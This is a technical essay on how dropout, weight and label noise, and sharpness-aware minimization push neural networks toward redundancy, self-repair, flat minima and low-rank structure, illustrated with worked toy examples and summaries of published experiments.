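The penalty can also make the network leave part of its task undone. Suppose a network with two hidden units has to multiply one input by 2 and another by 0.5. Without dropout, each unit could do one of these multiplications without error. At p = 0.5, this arrangement has a penalty of 2² + 0.5² = 4.25. The best network under dropout has a total loss of 1.58. It multiplies the first input by 1.33, with each unit contributing half, and ignores the second input.

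Mianjy and colleagues prove that, in the special case where the outgoing weights mirror the incoming ones, even local minima have equally important units, however low the dropout rate. This makes training likely to reach such a solution. They also trained linear networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units. The differences in importance between units disappeared, and they disappeared faster at higher dropout rates.

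This is a selection theorem in Wentworth's sense, though for a very small class of networks. It forces an even spread of influence rather than an integrator. Mianjy and colleagues left nonlinear and deeper networks to future work.

Zhang and Xu extended the analysis to some nonlinear networks, where dropout makes hidden units form groups. The incoming weights of the units in a group point in the same direction, so the units respond to the same pattern. Dropout favors this duplication because it incurs a smaller penalty than dividing the work among the units. For instance, two units might have to produce a combined output of 1 on each of two training examples. If each unit handles one example, their outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the penalty at p = 0.5 is 1 + 1 = 2. If each produces half of the output on both examples, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

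Their theorem covers networks with one input number and one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a line with bends in it. If the line fits all the training data but bends back and forth more often than necessary, or if two similar units bend it at different places between the same two neighboring data points, some tiny change in the weights lowers the dropout penalty and still fits the data. The penalty thus favors simpler lines and similar units that bend the line at the same point.

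In experiments that went beyond the theorem, units also aligned in networks with two hidden layers, and ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, had fewer distinct directions among its units when trained with dropout. When Zhang and Xu trained a network without dropout until it fitted its data and then switched dropout on, the network moved to an aligned solution. Random noise from training on only two examples at a time did not have this effect. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes how units can also align early in ordinary training without dropout, because many units that follow the same equation may converge on a few stable directions.

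### Clusters and shared features

Copies of a function might be scattered throughout a network or gathered into groups. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured how well image classifiers divide into clusters of units, with strong connections within clusters and weak connections between them. The experiments showed that dropout made networks more divisible. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), gives a reason to expect the opposite, since a unit that cannot rely on any single input should spread its weights over many.

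The table gives results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, divided into four clusters. The researchers trained ten networks in each condition and removed 90% of the weights toward the end of training. The middle columns show the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside it, so a lower number means a more divisible network. The last two columns show how many of the ten networks were more divisible than all 320 copies with randomly shuffled weights.

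| Images | Outside share, no dropout | Outside share, dropout | Beat all shuffles, no dropout | Beat all shuffles, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50% | 46% | 7 | 10 |
| Clothing | 47% | 43% | 10 | 10 |
| Photographs | 52% | 46% | 1 | 9 |

The effect is consistent but small. Even with dropout, more than 40% of a typical cluster's connection strength leads outside it, compared with about 50% in the shuffled copies. Dropout did not create clusters by itself, since networks that failed to learn random labels for random images were no more divisible than their shuffled copies. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, gave mixed results. In one design, which the researchers trained on small photographs, only the networks with both dropout and weight removal were clearly more divisible than shuffled ones. But six large classifiers that others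 had trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, were more divisible than nearly all their shuffled copies even without weight removal. When Filan and colleagues looked for two clusters instead of four or more, no fully connected network was clearly more divisible than its shuffled copies.

Alignment may explain part of the effect, because units that respond to the same pattern draw on the same inputs and would tend to fall into the same cluster. Neither version of the study tested this.

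Dropout also affects how many features a network represents. Networks often represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition, and a single neuron may then respond to several unrelated features. *Polysemantic Dropout* summarizes work by Marshall and Kirchner (2024), who argue that this sharing provides redundancy, because a feature spread over many neurons survives the loss of any one of them.

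*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that dropout reduced the estimated number of features in small networks, although the reasoning above might suggest that it would increase superposition. The networks learned three tasks at once, each of which was to tell whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the estimated number of features fell steadily, by up to half. The proposed explanation is that redundant copies use up capacity, so the network drops less essential features. In support of this, the number fell more sharply in narrow networks than in wide ones. The same trade occurs in the linear example above, where both hidden units took over the stronger job and the weaker job disappeared.

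### Dropout in today's language models

All of this would apply to large language models only if developers trained them with dropout, and they mostly no longer do. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the decline. The original rate in 2012 was 0.5, and the language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used 0.1 in 2019 and 2020. Reports on more recent open models such as LLaMA do not mention dropout. That omission is weak evidence about any one model, but Liu and colleagues describe the absence of dropout as the norm for large models.

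Dropout mainly prevents overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. According to *No Train No Gain* (2023), even the largest language models typically go through their training data only once, which leaves little opportunity to memorize. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggested setting the dropout rate to zero for the first pass through the data and raising it with each repetition.

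Liu and colleagues tested the practice by pretraining a BERT model and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at different dropout rates. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it at all. These models are small by current standards, but developers of larger models have also chosen to train without dropout.

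The same study offers indirect evidence that dropout creates redundancy in language models too. The researchers tried to change individual facts in the BERT models with MEND, a method that edits a model's weights, and succeeded slightly more often in models pretrained without dropout. They hypothesize that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit is more likely to miss some of them. A second method, which edits the model's internal activity instead of its weights, worked equally well on both kinds of model.

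Dropout remains useful when a model sees the same data many times. Liu and colleagues turned it on when they trained their BERT models further on smaller datasets. Dropout may therefore still favor copies in such later training, but this pressure is absent from most pretraining, where a large model acquires most of its structure.

### Self-repair without dropout

Language models nevertheless still work when some of their parts are removed. Most are transformers, stacks of layers that each add their output to a running total called the residual stream. The final total determines a score, called the logit, for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately.

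Because the components' contributions to a token's logit are summed, researchers can calculate how much each component's own output adds. They can then replace that output with the component's output on an unrelated text and measure how far the logit falls. If a component adds 0.5 to the logit but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3, an effect researchers call self-repair.

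In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts and found self-repair. When they disabled all the attention heads in one layer, those in a later layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, lowered it less. Together, these responses compensated for about 70% of the drop in that logit in the middle layers.

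Earlier researchers had found similar backup behavior in GPT-2 and suggested dropout as the cause. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without any dropout, so dropout is not required for it. Dropout could still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual attention heads in several families of models as they processed ordinary text. Self-repair, in which the rest of the model compensates for the lost head, was widespread. It was usually incomplete but sometimes more than made up for the loss, and it varied greatly from one token to the next. They identified two mechanisms, neither of which requires pressure for robustness.

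One cause of self-repair is normalization. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The logit then falls to 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute very roughly 30% of self-repair to this by-product of the arithmetic.

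The other mechanism depends on erasure. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The drop is small because the model was already canceling most of the first component's contribution, not because a backup took over. A few neurons often did much of the canceling, but they differed from prompt to prompt.

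Such cancellation is common between neighboring layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the model tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The pattern develops during pretraining. The next layer opposed a layer's contribution more strongly when the researchers doubled it, and in some cases added more in the direction of the missing contribution when they removed it.

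Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the two exceptions, GPT-2 and Phi, may be due to the models' dropout blocks. The penalty derived above makes this plausible. At p = 0.5, contributions of 1 and −0.7 from two units that drop out independently have a penalty of 1.49, whereas a single contribution of 0.3, their sum, has a penalty of 0.09. Dropout may therefore discourage one form of self-repair while encouraging copies. The argument is weaker for units in different layers, because the second contribution can adjust if the first is missing. Two exceptions are also weak evidence, since the model families differ in many other ways and a model can contain dropout blocks with the rate set to zero.

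Rushing and Nanda also discuss a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds an estimate of the next token and each layer reduces the remaining error. A later layer would then correct the error left by a missing head as it corrects any other. If every layer removed 10% of the remaining error, 11 layers would remove 69% of a disturbance. The residual stream would work much like an integrator, because it accumulates corrections and keeps its value when the layers add nothing. But the number of remaining layers would limit its precision, and the running total is built into the transformer's design rather than learned in training.

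The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed. Some heads contribute less when researchers add the heads' own output to their input, as if the job were already done. But heads that perform certain basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to have backups.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that training could favor self-repair directly, even without dropout. An unlucky gradient descent update might occasionally break a component, and a network that tolerated such failures would then keep a lower loss. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture. Unlike a unit silenced by dropout, a component broken this way would stay broken until later updates repaired it.

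## Weight noise, gradient noise and the preference for flat minima

Unlike dropout, which disturbs some units drastically, weight noise disturbs every weight slightly. At each training step, the program adds a small random number to each weight, computes the gradient of the disturbed network's loss, and uses it to update the undisturbed weights. Training with such noise favors flat minima, around which the loss rises slowly in most directions. Training without added noise can also favor flat minima, because its own updates keep disturbing the weights.

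### The penalty on curvature

Suppose that the noise ε on each weight is independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped), with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the noise is small, the loss of the disturbed network is approximately

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + Σ g_i·ε_i + ½ Σ H_ij·ε_i·ε_j,

where g_i is the slope of the loss in weight i and H_ij is an entry of the Hessian. The slope terms average to zero because each ε_i is positive as often as negative. Products of two different ε's also average to zero, while ε_i² averages σ². This leaves

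average loss ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2) · tr H,

where tr H is the Hessian trace. Training with weight noise therefore minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the trace.

Unlike the ordinary loss, this penalty can distinguish the two toy circuits of the first section. With σ = 0.1 and u = 5, noise on a and b adds 0.5 to the loss of the cancellation circuit. Noise on a adds nothing to the settled loss of the integral circuit, as long as the noise stays constant while the circuit settles. A network that processes its input in a single pass has no time to settle, so the penalty gives an integrator no advantage there.

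A network with two weights shows what the penalty favors instead. The network multiplies its input by w1 and then by w2, and should return the input unchanged. Its loss on an input of 1 is L = (w1·w2 − 1)². The second derivatives are 2w2² with respect to w1 and 2w1² with respect to w2, so the trace of the Hessian is 2(w1² + w2²).

| w1, w2 | Loss without noise | Hessian trace | Loss added by noise, σ = 0.1 |
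|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 2, 0.5 | 0 | 8.5 | 0.04 |
| 10, 0.1 | 0 | 200 | 1.0 |

All three networks compute the same function, but their tolerance of noise differs by a factor of 50. At (10, 0.1), raising w2 by 0.1 doubles the output, and lowering it by 0.1 reduces it to zero. Noise therefore favors the balanced weights. Like dropout, it also shrinks the output slightly, because the best weights under this noise are both about 0.995, which gives a product of 0.99 instead of 1.

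Unlike dropout, this noise does not favor copies of hidden units. If a hundred hidden units share the multiplication, the lowest possible trace is still 4.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this kind of rescaling to challenge a popular explanation of why networks generalize, or perform well on data outside their training set, which is that training finds flat minima. In a network of ReLUs, multiplying the weights into a layer by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of it by α leaves the output unchanged. This divides the second derivatives for the incoming weights by α² and multiplies those for the outgoing weights by α². Any minimum with some curvature thus has an equivalent that is as sharp as one likes and generalizes equally well.

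It does not help to measure flatness by the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays below some threshold. Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided no layer's weights are all zero. In the two-weight example, the loss is below 0.01 wherever the product is between 0.9 and 1.1. This strip narrows as w1 grows but never closes, and its area is infinite.

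One reply, made in *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020), is that rescaling can make flat minima sharp but cannot make every sharp minimum flat, because it leaves the ratio between the curvatures of two weights in the same layer unchanged. In the two-weight example, no rescaling lowers the trace below 4. If the network had to triple its input, the lowest trace would be 12. The lowest trace is therefore a property of the function the network computes, although the trace at any particular setting of the weights also depends on how they are scaled.

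Another reply is to change the measure, as *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) does. A simple way is to make the noise proportional to each weight. If every weight varies by about 10% of its own size, the added loss is about 0.02 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). A mutation that slows an enzyme by some percentage is more like this proportional noise than like noise of a fixed size. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) described the general problem as unsolved, because rescaling individual neurons could still change the proposed measures.

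The objection weakens flatness as an explanation of generalization, but not as a description of robustness. The network at (10, 0.1) is fragile under noise of a fixed size. A trained network's robustness to such noise therefore depends on which of many equivalent weight settings training reaches.

### Drift toward flat minima under label noise

Training programs usually estimate the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. The estimates vary from batch to batch, and this gradient noise moves the weights around. But if the network fits every example perfectly, every batch has a gradient of zero and the noise disappears. Theorists therefore often study label noise, in which the program adds a fresh random error to the correct answers at every step.

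The two-weight network shows how this flattens a solution. Let z be the error in the target at one step and η the step size, also called the learning rate. The update changes w1 to w1 − r·w2 and w2 to w2 − r·w1, where r = 2η(w1·w2 − 1 − z). Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives

new (w1² − w2²) = (1 − r²) × old (w1² − w2²).

The imbalance between the weights shrinks whether the error r is positive or negative, so random errors that average to zero still push the weights steadily toward (1, 1). Without label noise, r is zero once w1·w2 = 1, and the weights stop changing, however unbalanced they are.

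With η = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for z, r² averages about 0.0001, so the drift takes about 6,900 steps to halve the imbalance, whereas an error in the product near (2, 0.5) halves in about eight. Making η ten times smaller would slow the fitting by a factor of ten and the drift by a factor of a hundred.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues proved a local result of this kind for networks of any width and depth in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019). Under label noise and squared-error loss, a zero-error setting of the weights attracts nearby settings only if, among zero-error settings, it locally minimizes a measure of how strongly the network's outputs on the training examples respond to changes in the weights. At zero error, this measure is proportional to the Hessian trace. The network therefore first fits the data,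 then drifts much more slowly among settings that fit equally well.

In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) extended the result from a small neighborhood to longer training. They take half the squared error as the loss and show that label noise of standard deviation s acts like a penalty with strength λ = η·s²/B, where B is the batch size. For small steps, the penalty is (λ/4) · tr H, because label noise makes the weights fluctuate with a variance of about λ/2 in every curved direction, and the weight-noise formula multiplies half of this variance by the trace. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, makes the penalty ten times stronger at its usual setting of 0.9.

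Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, identify the natural time scale of the drift as a number of steps proportional to 1/η². Blanc and colleagues analyzed only about η^(−1.6) steps, in which the weights move about η^0.4, too short a distance to matter when steps are small. Li and colleagues describe the solutions as a valley floor. Noise moves the weights rapidly back and forth across the valley, which creates a slow, steady motion along it. Jumping to a different valley would take a number of steps exponential in 1/η.

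Damian and colleagues tested whether label noise can improve solutions that generalize poorly. They started an 18-layer image classifier from two sets of weights that fit the training data perfectly but classified only 76% and 48% of new images correctly, then trained it with random errors in 20% of the labels. Starting from the better weights, the network became as accurate as one trained normally from random weights, and starting from the worse ones, it came within 1% of that accuracy. The Hessian trace fell as accuracy rose.

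Ordinary batch noise is less predictable. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which it drives the weights around a cycle forever, so it cannot be acting as a penalty on any fixed quantity. But label noise is equivalent to several copies of each example with conflicting answers, and Blanc and colleagues suggest that hard-to-fit data might have a similar effect. Text is plausibly such data, because the same words can continue in many ways, so a language model can never predict them all perfectly.

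### The stability limit

Even without noise, gradient descent with a large step size cannot settle in sharp minima. If the loss along one direction is ½Sx², where S is the curvature, each step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. When S is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x jumps back and forth across the minimum and lands farther away each time. With η = 0.01, the limit on S is 200. The distance from the minimum grows by 10% per step at S = 210 and shrinks by 10% per step at S = 190.

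In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and co-workers showed that neural networks train close to this limit when every step uses the full training set. The largest curvature of the loss in any direction, which they call the sharpness, tends to rise until it reaches 2/η. The weights then start to oscillate and the loss increases for a while. Then the sharpness drops below the limit, the oscillations die down, and the cycle repeats. Over the long run, the loss still falls.

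Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain the drop with an argument much like the one for weight noise. When the weights are displaced by x along the sharpest direction, the gradient contains an extra term, ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness S, so each step also moves the weights toward lower sharpness. On average, the swings add a penalty of ½ · (variance of the swings) · S, the same expression as for weight noise in that direction alone.

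This penalty varies in strength. Cohen and colleagues calculate the variance of the swings at which it exactly cancels the sharpness's tendency to rise, and the measured swings match the calculation. Their equation for the smoothed path of the weights also stays close to the real path in several kinds of network.

The mechanism has the form of integral feedback. Near the limit, the logarithm of the swings' size changes by about η(S − 2/η) per step, so it accumulates the difference between the sharpness S and a set point of 2/η. Larger swings then push the sharpness down. This integrator is part of the training process, not the trained network, and the swings can only lower the sharpness.

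This mechanism has no effect below the limit. In the two-weight network, η = 0.1 sets a limit of 20, which excludes solutions more unbalanced than about (3.15, 0.32). Weights at (3, 0.33) stay where they are, whereas label noise would slowly move them to (1, 1). The penalty from label noise also depends on how close a curvature is to the limit. At 95% of 2/η, it is about three times as large as the trace formula gives.

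Developers usually train language models with Adam, which scales the steps for each weight separately. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) derive Adam's curvature limit, which is about 38/η at a common momentum setting of 0.9. The limit applies to the curvature after Adam's rescaling, so Adam can tolerate high curvature in weights for which it takes small steps.

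### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization, which Pierre Foret and co-workers introduced in 2021, disturbs the weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest. At each step, the program computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ in that direction, and computes the gradient again there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with the second gradient, so each step requires two gradient computations instead of one.

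The aim is to minimize the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights. Damian and colleagues note that near a minimum, this highest loss exceeds the loss at the weights themselves by about (ρ²/2) times the largest curvature. With ρ = 0.1, the two-weight network again has added losses of about 0.02 at (1, 1) and 1.0 at (10, 0.1), since each minimum curves in only one direction. In a large network, the two methods differ greatly. Random noise of total length ρ spreads over all the weights and adds ρ²/2 times the average curvature. A network with a million weights might have one very sharp direction that hardly affects this average but determines the worst case.

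### Step size, batch size and mutation rate

The table compares the pressures toward flatness. The formula for label noise uses half the squared error as the loss.

| Pressure | Form | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Weight noise of size σ | (σ²/2) × trace | At every step |
| Label noise of size s | (η·s²/4B) × trace | Over about B/(η²s²) steps |
| Stability limit | Largest curvature stays near or below 2/η | Once curvature has risen to the limit |
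| Sharpness-aware minimization | (ρ²/2) × largest curvature | At every step |

Training length matters most for label noise. In the two-weight example, the drift has a time scale of 10,000 steps when each step uses one noisy label. Averaging a hundred independently noisy labels at each step would lengthen the time scale to a million steps, so a run of 100,000 steps would barely flatten the solution.

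The ratio η/B has much the same role as the mutation rate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, derive the probability that noisy training, run for long enough, ends up in each of several loss basins. Training favors the basin with the lowest value of

F = L + (τ/2) · log det H,

where log det H is the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures in all directions and τ is a noise level proportional to η/B. Suppose that basin A has a loss 0.01 lower than basin B, but that its sum of logarithms is higher by 5. The two values of F are equal at τ = 0.004, and above this noise level training favors the flatter basin B. Survival of the flattest has a threshold of the same form, where a difference in fitness divided by a difference in robustness gives the critical mutation rate.

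When the solutions are equally good, the strength of the disturbance affects only how fast the system moves toward the more robust ones. Label noise eventually moves the weights toward low-trace solutions for any sufficiently small step size η, but the time this takes depends on η. Similarly, the mutation rate does not affect the average number of neutral neighbors that members of a large population eventually have.

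Unlike an evolving population, which can gain robustness by losing fragile lineages, gradient training follows a single network. It can still find flat solutions because, when noise displaces the weights, the gradient at the new point depends partly on how the curvature changes. The network's fluctuations over time take the place of a population's spread over many genotypes.

Zhou and colleagues tested the role of η/B in language models with up to 170 million parameters. At one point in training, they divided the step size by 16, multiplied the batch size by 16, or did both by a factor of 4. Each of these changes divides η/B by 16, and all three produced nearly identical loss curves. Dividing the step size by only 4 produced a different curve. Small batches also led to wider basins, and large batches to deeper ones.

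These results support η/B as the relevant quantity, but not necessarily the formula for F. That formula describes training that has had time to move between basins, and Li and colleagues point out that this may take exponentially many steps. Either way, the pressure toward flat minima weakens late in a typical run because developers reduce the step size, which lowers the noise and raises the stability limit.

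### Flatness and performance on new data

The belief that flat minima generalize well began with an argument about description length. Weights at a flat minimum need less precision, so a shorter message can describe them, and simpler models tend to generalize better. A weight that tolerates errors of 0.1 instead of 0.001 needs about 6.6 fewer bits. Experiments seemed to support this argument. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) cites an influential 2017 finding that larger batches led to sharper minima and more errors on new data.

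Later evidence was less favorable to the idea that flatter minima generalize better. In 2023 Maksym Andriushchenko and co-workers compared many definitions of sharpness, mostly in transformers, and found that sharpness was related more to training settings such as step size than to generalization. Kalra and colleagues call the evidence mixed, since flatter solutions do better in some settings and worse in others.

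In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) separated flatness from other influences by training small transformers on addition modulo 97 or 113. On this task, a network can memorize its training examples, perform poorly on all others for a long time and then suddenly generalize, a pattern called grokking. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, normally causes this late generalization.

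Sharpness-aware minimization alone produced the flattest solutions, but none of its 180 runs generalized. With weight decay, 99% of 200 runs generalized, although their solutions were much sharper. In one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 113, the largest curvature averaged 0.055 with weight decay and 0.0007 with sharpness-aware minimization at its mildest setting. These flatter networks answered only 31% of new problems correctly. Dividing the curvature by the squared size of the weights did not change the ranking, so the overall scale of the weights does not explain it. Part of the flatness may reflect confidence, because the curvature of the loss in these experiments shrinks as a network assigns higher probability to its answers, right or wrong.

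Flatness did help once weight decay was present. With both, the network generalized in as little as a quarter of the passes through the data that it needed with weight decay alone, though each step took more computation. Harwani also constructs a memorizing network and a generalizing one with the same Hessian trace. The memorizing network has a separate neuron for each training example, while the generalizing network's neurons respond to patterns that many examples share. The traces are equal because exactly one neuron is active for each example in both networks. With enough examples, however, the generalizing network has smaller weights overall.

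Other recent work still finds uses for flatness:

- Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, argue that one should measure a soft version of the Hessian's rank, roughly the number of directions with substantial curvature. They prove that this predicts the gap between performance on training data and on new data if, among other conditions, the network's confidence matches its accuracy.
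- Ramasubramanian, Freed and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning by Converging to Flatter Minima*, applied sharpness-aware minimization to networks that predict the results of an agent's actions. The predictions of future reward improved, and so did the agents' scores in games and simulated robot control.
- University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes work by Lawrence Wang and Stephen Roberts (2026), who attribute part of the good generalization of neural networks to training instabilities that move the weights to flatter regions.

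For language models, *TuneAhead* (2026) measures the left side of the weight-noise formula directly. After a short trial of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), the method adds Gaussian noise to the model's weights and measures the average rise in loss. It uses this rise as one of several signals to predict how well full fine-tuning will work, and a smaller rise is associated with better results on new data. Estimating the Hessian trace itself would take too much computation and be too unstable in a large model.

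Language models can become sharper as they improve during pretraining. Kalra and colleagues measured sharpness as 2 divided by the smallest step size that would raise the loss. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, sharpness fell rapidly at first and then rose throughout the rest of pretraining on 4 trillion tokens. It rose again during a further stage of training on selected data. The rise was possible because the falling step size kept raising the sharpness at which training becomes unstable. This rise may affect how well a finished model tolerates rounding of its weights.

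In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the models trained with large batches were sharper and also predicted new text better after the same number of steps. But they had trained on up to 16 times as much text, so this does not show that sharpness itself helped. Flatness, like dropout, probably helps less when a model trains on each text only once than it did in the older image experiments.

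## Models in which flatness determines internal structure

Noise during training favors weights with a low Hessian trace, but we cannot infer a network's internal structure from that preference alone. Theorists have derived that structure for a few models simple enough to solve. Their results are the closest counterpart in network training to the necessity theorems for chemical circuits.

### Low rank in deep linear networks

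A deep linear network with L layers multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn, which is equivalent to multiplying it by the single matrix M = W_L···W_2·W_1. Suppose each training example measures one weighted sum of M's entries, and there are fewer examples than entries. Many matrices then fit the data perfectly, and many combinations of layers produce each matrix. In *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023) studied which M results from the perfectly fitting combination with the lowest Hessian trace.

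The singular values of the matrix M are the factors by which it stretches its input along its principal directions. The rank of M is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm N is their sum. If the rank is 3, the output depends on only three combinations of the inputs.

The theorem requires a condition on the data called restricted isometry. For every matrix of rank 1, the average squared measurement must equal the sum of the matrix's squared entries to within a fraction δ, so that the measurements cannot overlook any such matrix. Under this condition, the lowest Hessian trace among all networks that compute M is proportional to

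N^(2 − 2/L),

again to within a fraction δ. The flattest network that fits the data therefore has nearly the lowest possible nuclear norm, which tends to mean a low rank.

For example, suppose that M is a 2×2 matrix and that the data fix every entry at 1 except the bottom-right one. These measurements do not satisfy restricted isometry, but an exact formula exists for two layers, and it implies that the flattest network fills in a 1. Both rows are then the same, so the rank is 1. Minimizing the sum of squared entries would instead fill in a 0, which gives a rank of 2.

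The proof starts from the fact that, at zero loss, the Hessian trace is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient. Under restricted isometry, this average becomes a sum of L terms, one per layer. Each term is the squared size of everything before that layer times the squared size of everything after it. Because the terms are positive, their sum is at least L times their geometric mean. The factors of the geometric mean can be regrouped so that, at each boundary between layers, the size of everything before the boundary is multiplied by the size of everything after it. Each of these products is at least N, which gives a lower bound on the trace that a suitably balanced network reaches. In the two-weight network of the previous section, the argument reduces to w1² + w2² ≥ 2|w1·w2|, with equality when the weights have the same magnitude.

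Gatmiry and colleagues tested the theorem on a matrix of rank 3 with 3,600 entries, using 600 random measurements and networks of 2 to 10 layers. Under label noise, the Hessian trace and the nuclear norm fell together until the nuclear norm reached its lowest possible value, and the error on new measurements dropped sharply. Without label noise, that error stayed much larger.

The result depends on the data as well as on flatness. If the only measurement is the sum of the diagonal entries of a symmetric matrix, the lowest trace of the Hessian is proportional to the sum of |s|^(2 − 2/L) over the matrix's singular values s. When the number of layers L is large, the exponent is close to 2 and flatness favors a higher rank, because two singular values of 0.5 contribute about 0.5 in total, while a single one of 1 contributes 1.

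Even where the theorem applies, it narrows down what the network computes but not how. Rotating any layer's output and reversing the rotation in the next layer leaves the Hessian trace unchanged. The flattest network responds as little as possible to small changes in its weights, but nothing in it compensates for a damaged weight.

### Units that sharpness-aware minimization switches off

Sharpness-aware minimization also lowers feature rank in nonlinear networks. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's feature rank as the number of independent directions that account for 99% of the variation in its outputs.

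The mechanism was found in a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, trained to imitate a network with three ReLUs. The feature rank, measured here with a stricter threshold of 99.99%, was 19 after ordinary training and 4 after sharpness-aware minimization. At the strongest setting of sharpness-aware minimization, only 10 of the 100 units were active on any training example.

To a first approximation, sharpness-aware minimization minimizes the loss plus a multiple of the length of its gradient. The gradient for a unit's outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's output, so smaller outputs make the gradient shorter. Each update therefore contains a term that lowers the weighted sum inside every active unit. Another term fits the data and keeps the necessary units active. The other units can end up with a negative sum, and so zero output, on every training example. The remaining weights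 grow, whereas they don't under weight decay.

A unit that is always off adds nothing to the curvature, because small changes in its weights do not affect the output. This network is robust because it has fewer active units. Dropout leads to the opposite arrangement, in which many units contribute to each function.

In larger networks, the drop in rank is common but its cause varies. In each of five published image classifier designs, the feature rank halfway through the network was lower after sharpness-aware minimization, in one case 250 instead of 387. In an 18-layer classifier, 77% of the units in the last block remained active at the method's strongest setting, compared with 100% after ordinary training. This loss of active units explains part of the drop in rank. In a transformer that learned to match images with captions, no fewer units were active, but the attention layers added fewer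 new directions to the features.

Low rank by itself also helped little. When Andriushchenko and colleagues forced the last layer of the image-caption model to have a low rank, the error rate fell from 23.3% to 22.7% in one direction of matching and rose from 22.2% to 22.9% in the other. Sharpness-aware minimization lowered the same error rates by 4.7 and 3.0 percentage points.

### Separately trained networks with the same representation

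A layer's representation of an input is the list of its units' outputs. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, large models tend toward similar representations even if they have different designs and learn from different data. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) explain a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) that establishes an exact version of this hypothesis for deep linear networks.

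Each network in the theorem is a stack of trainable matrices between two fixed ones, which stand for the rest of a larger model. Two such networks may differ in depth, width, starting weights and fixed matrices. They may also be trained on different versions of the same data, with the inputs mixed or rescaled by an invertible matrix. The training targets contain random errors that do not depend on the input. Stochastic gradient descent approximately minimizes the loss plus the step size times the average squared length of the gradient, so among networks that fit equally well, it tends toward those with the smallest gradients. The theorem states that, in the limit of small steps, every layer of one network has the same representation as every layer of the other, up to rotation and scale.

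A network with two hidden units shows why. Suppose it must return two independent inputs, x1 and x2, each with variance 1. Its hidden layer could hold (x1, x2) or (10·x1, x2), since the next layer can undo the scaling. If a hidden unit holds c times its input, the average squared gradients for its incoming and outgoing weights are proportional to 2/c² and 2c². Their sum is lowest at c = 1 for both units, so the hidden layer holds (x1, x2) or a rotation of it.

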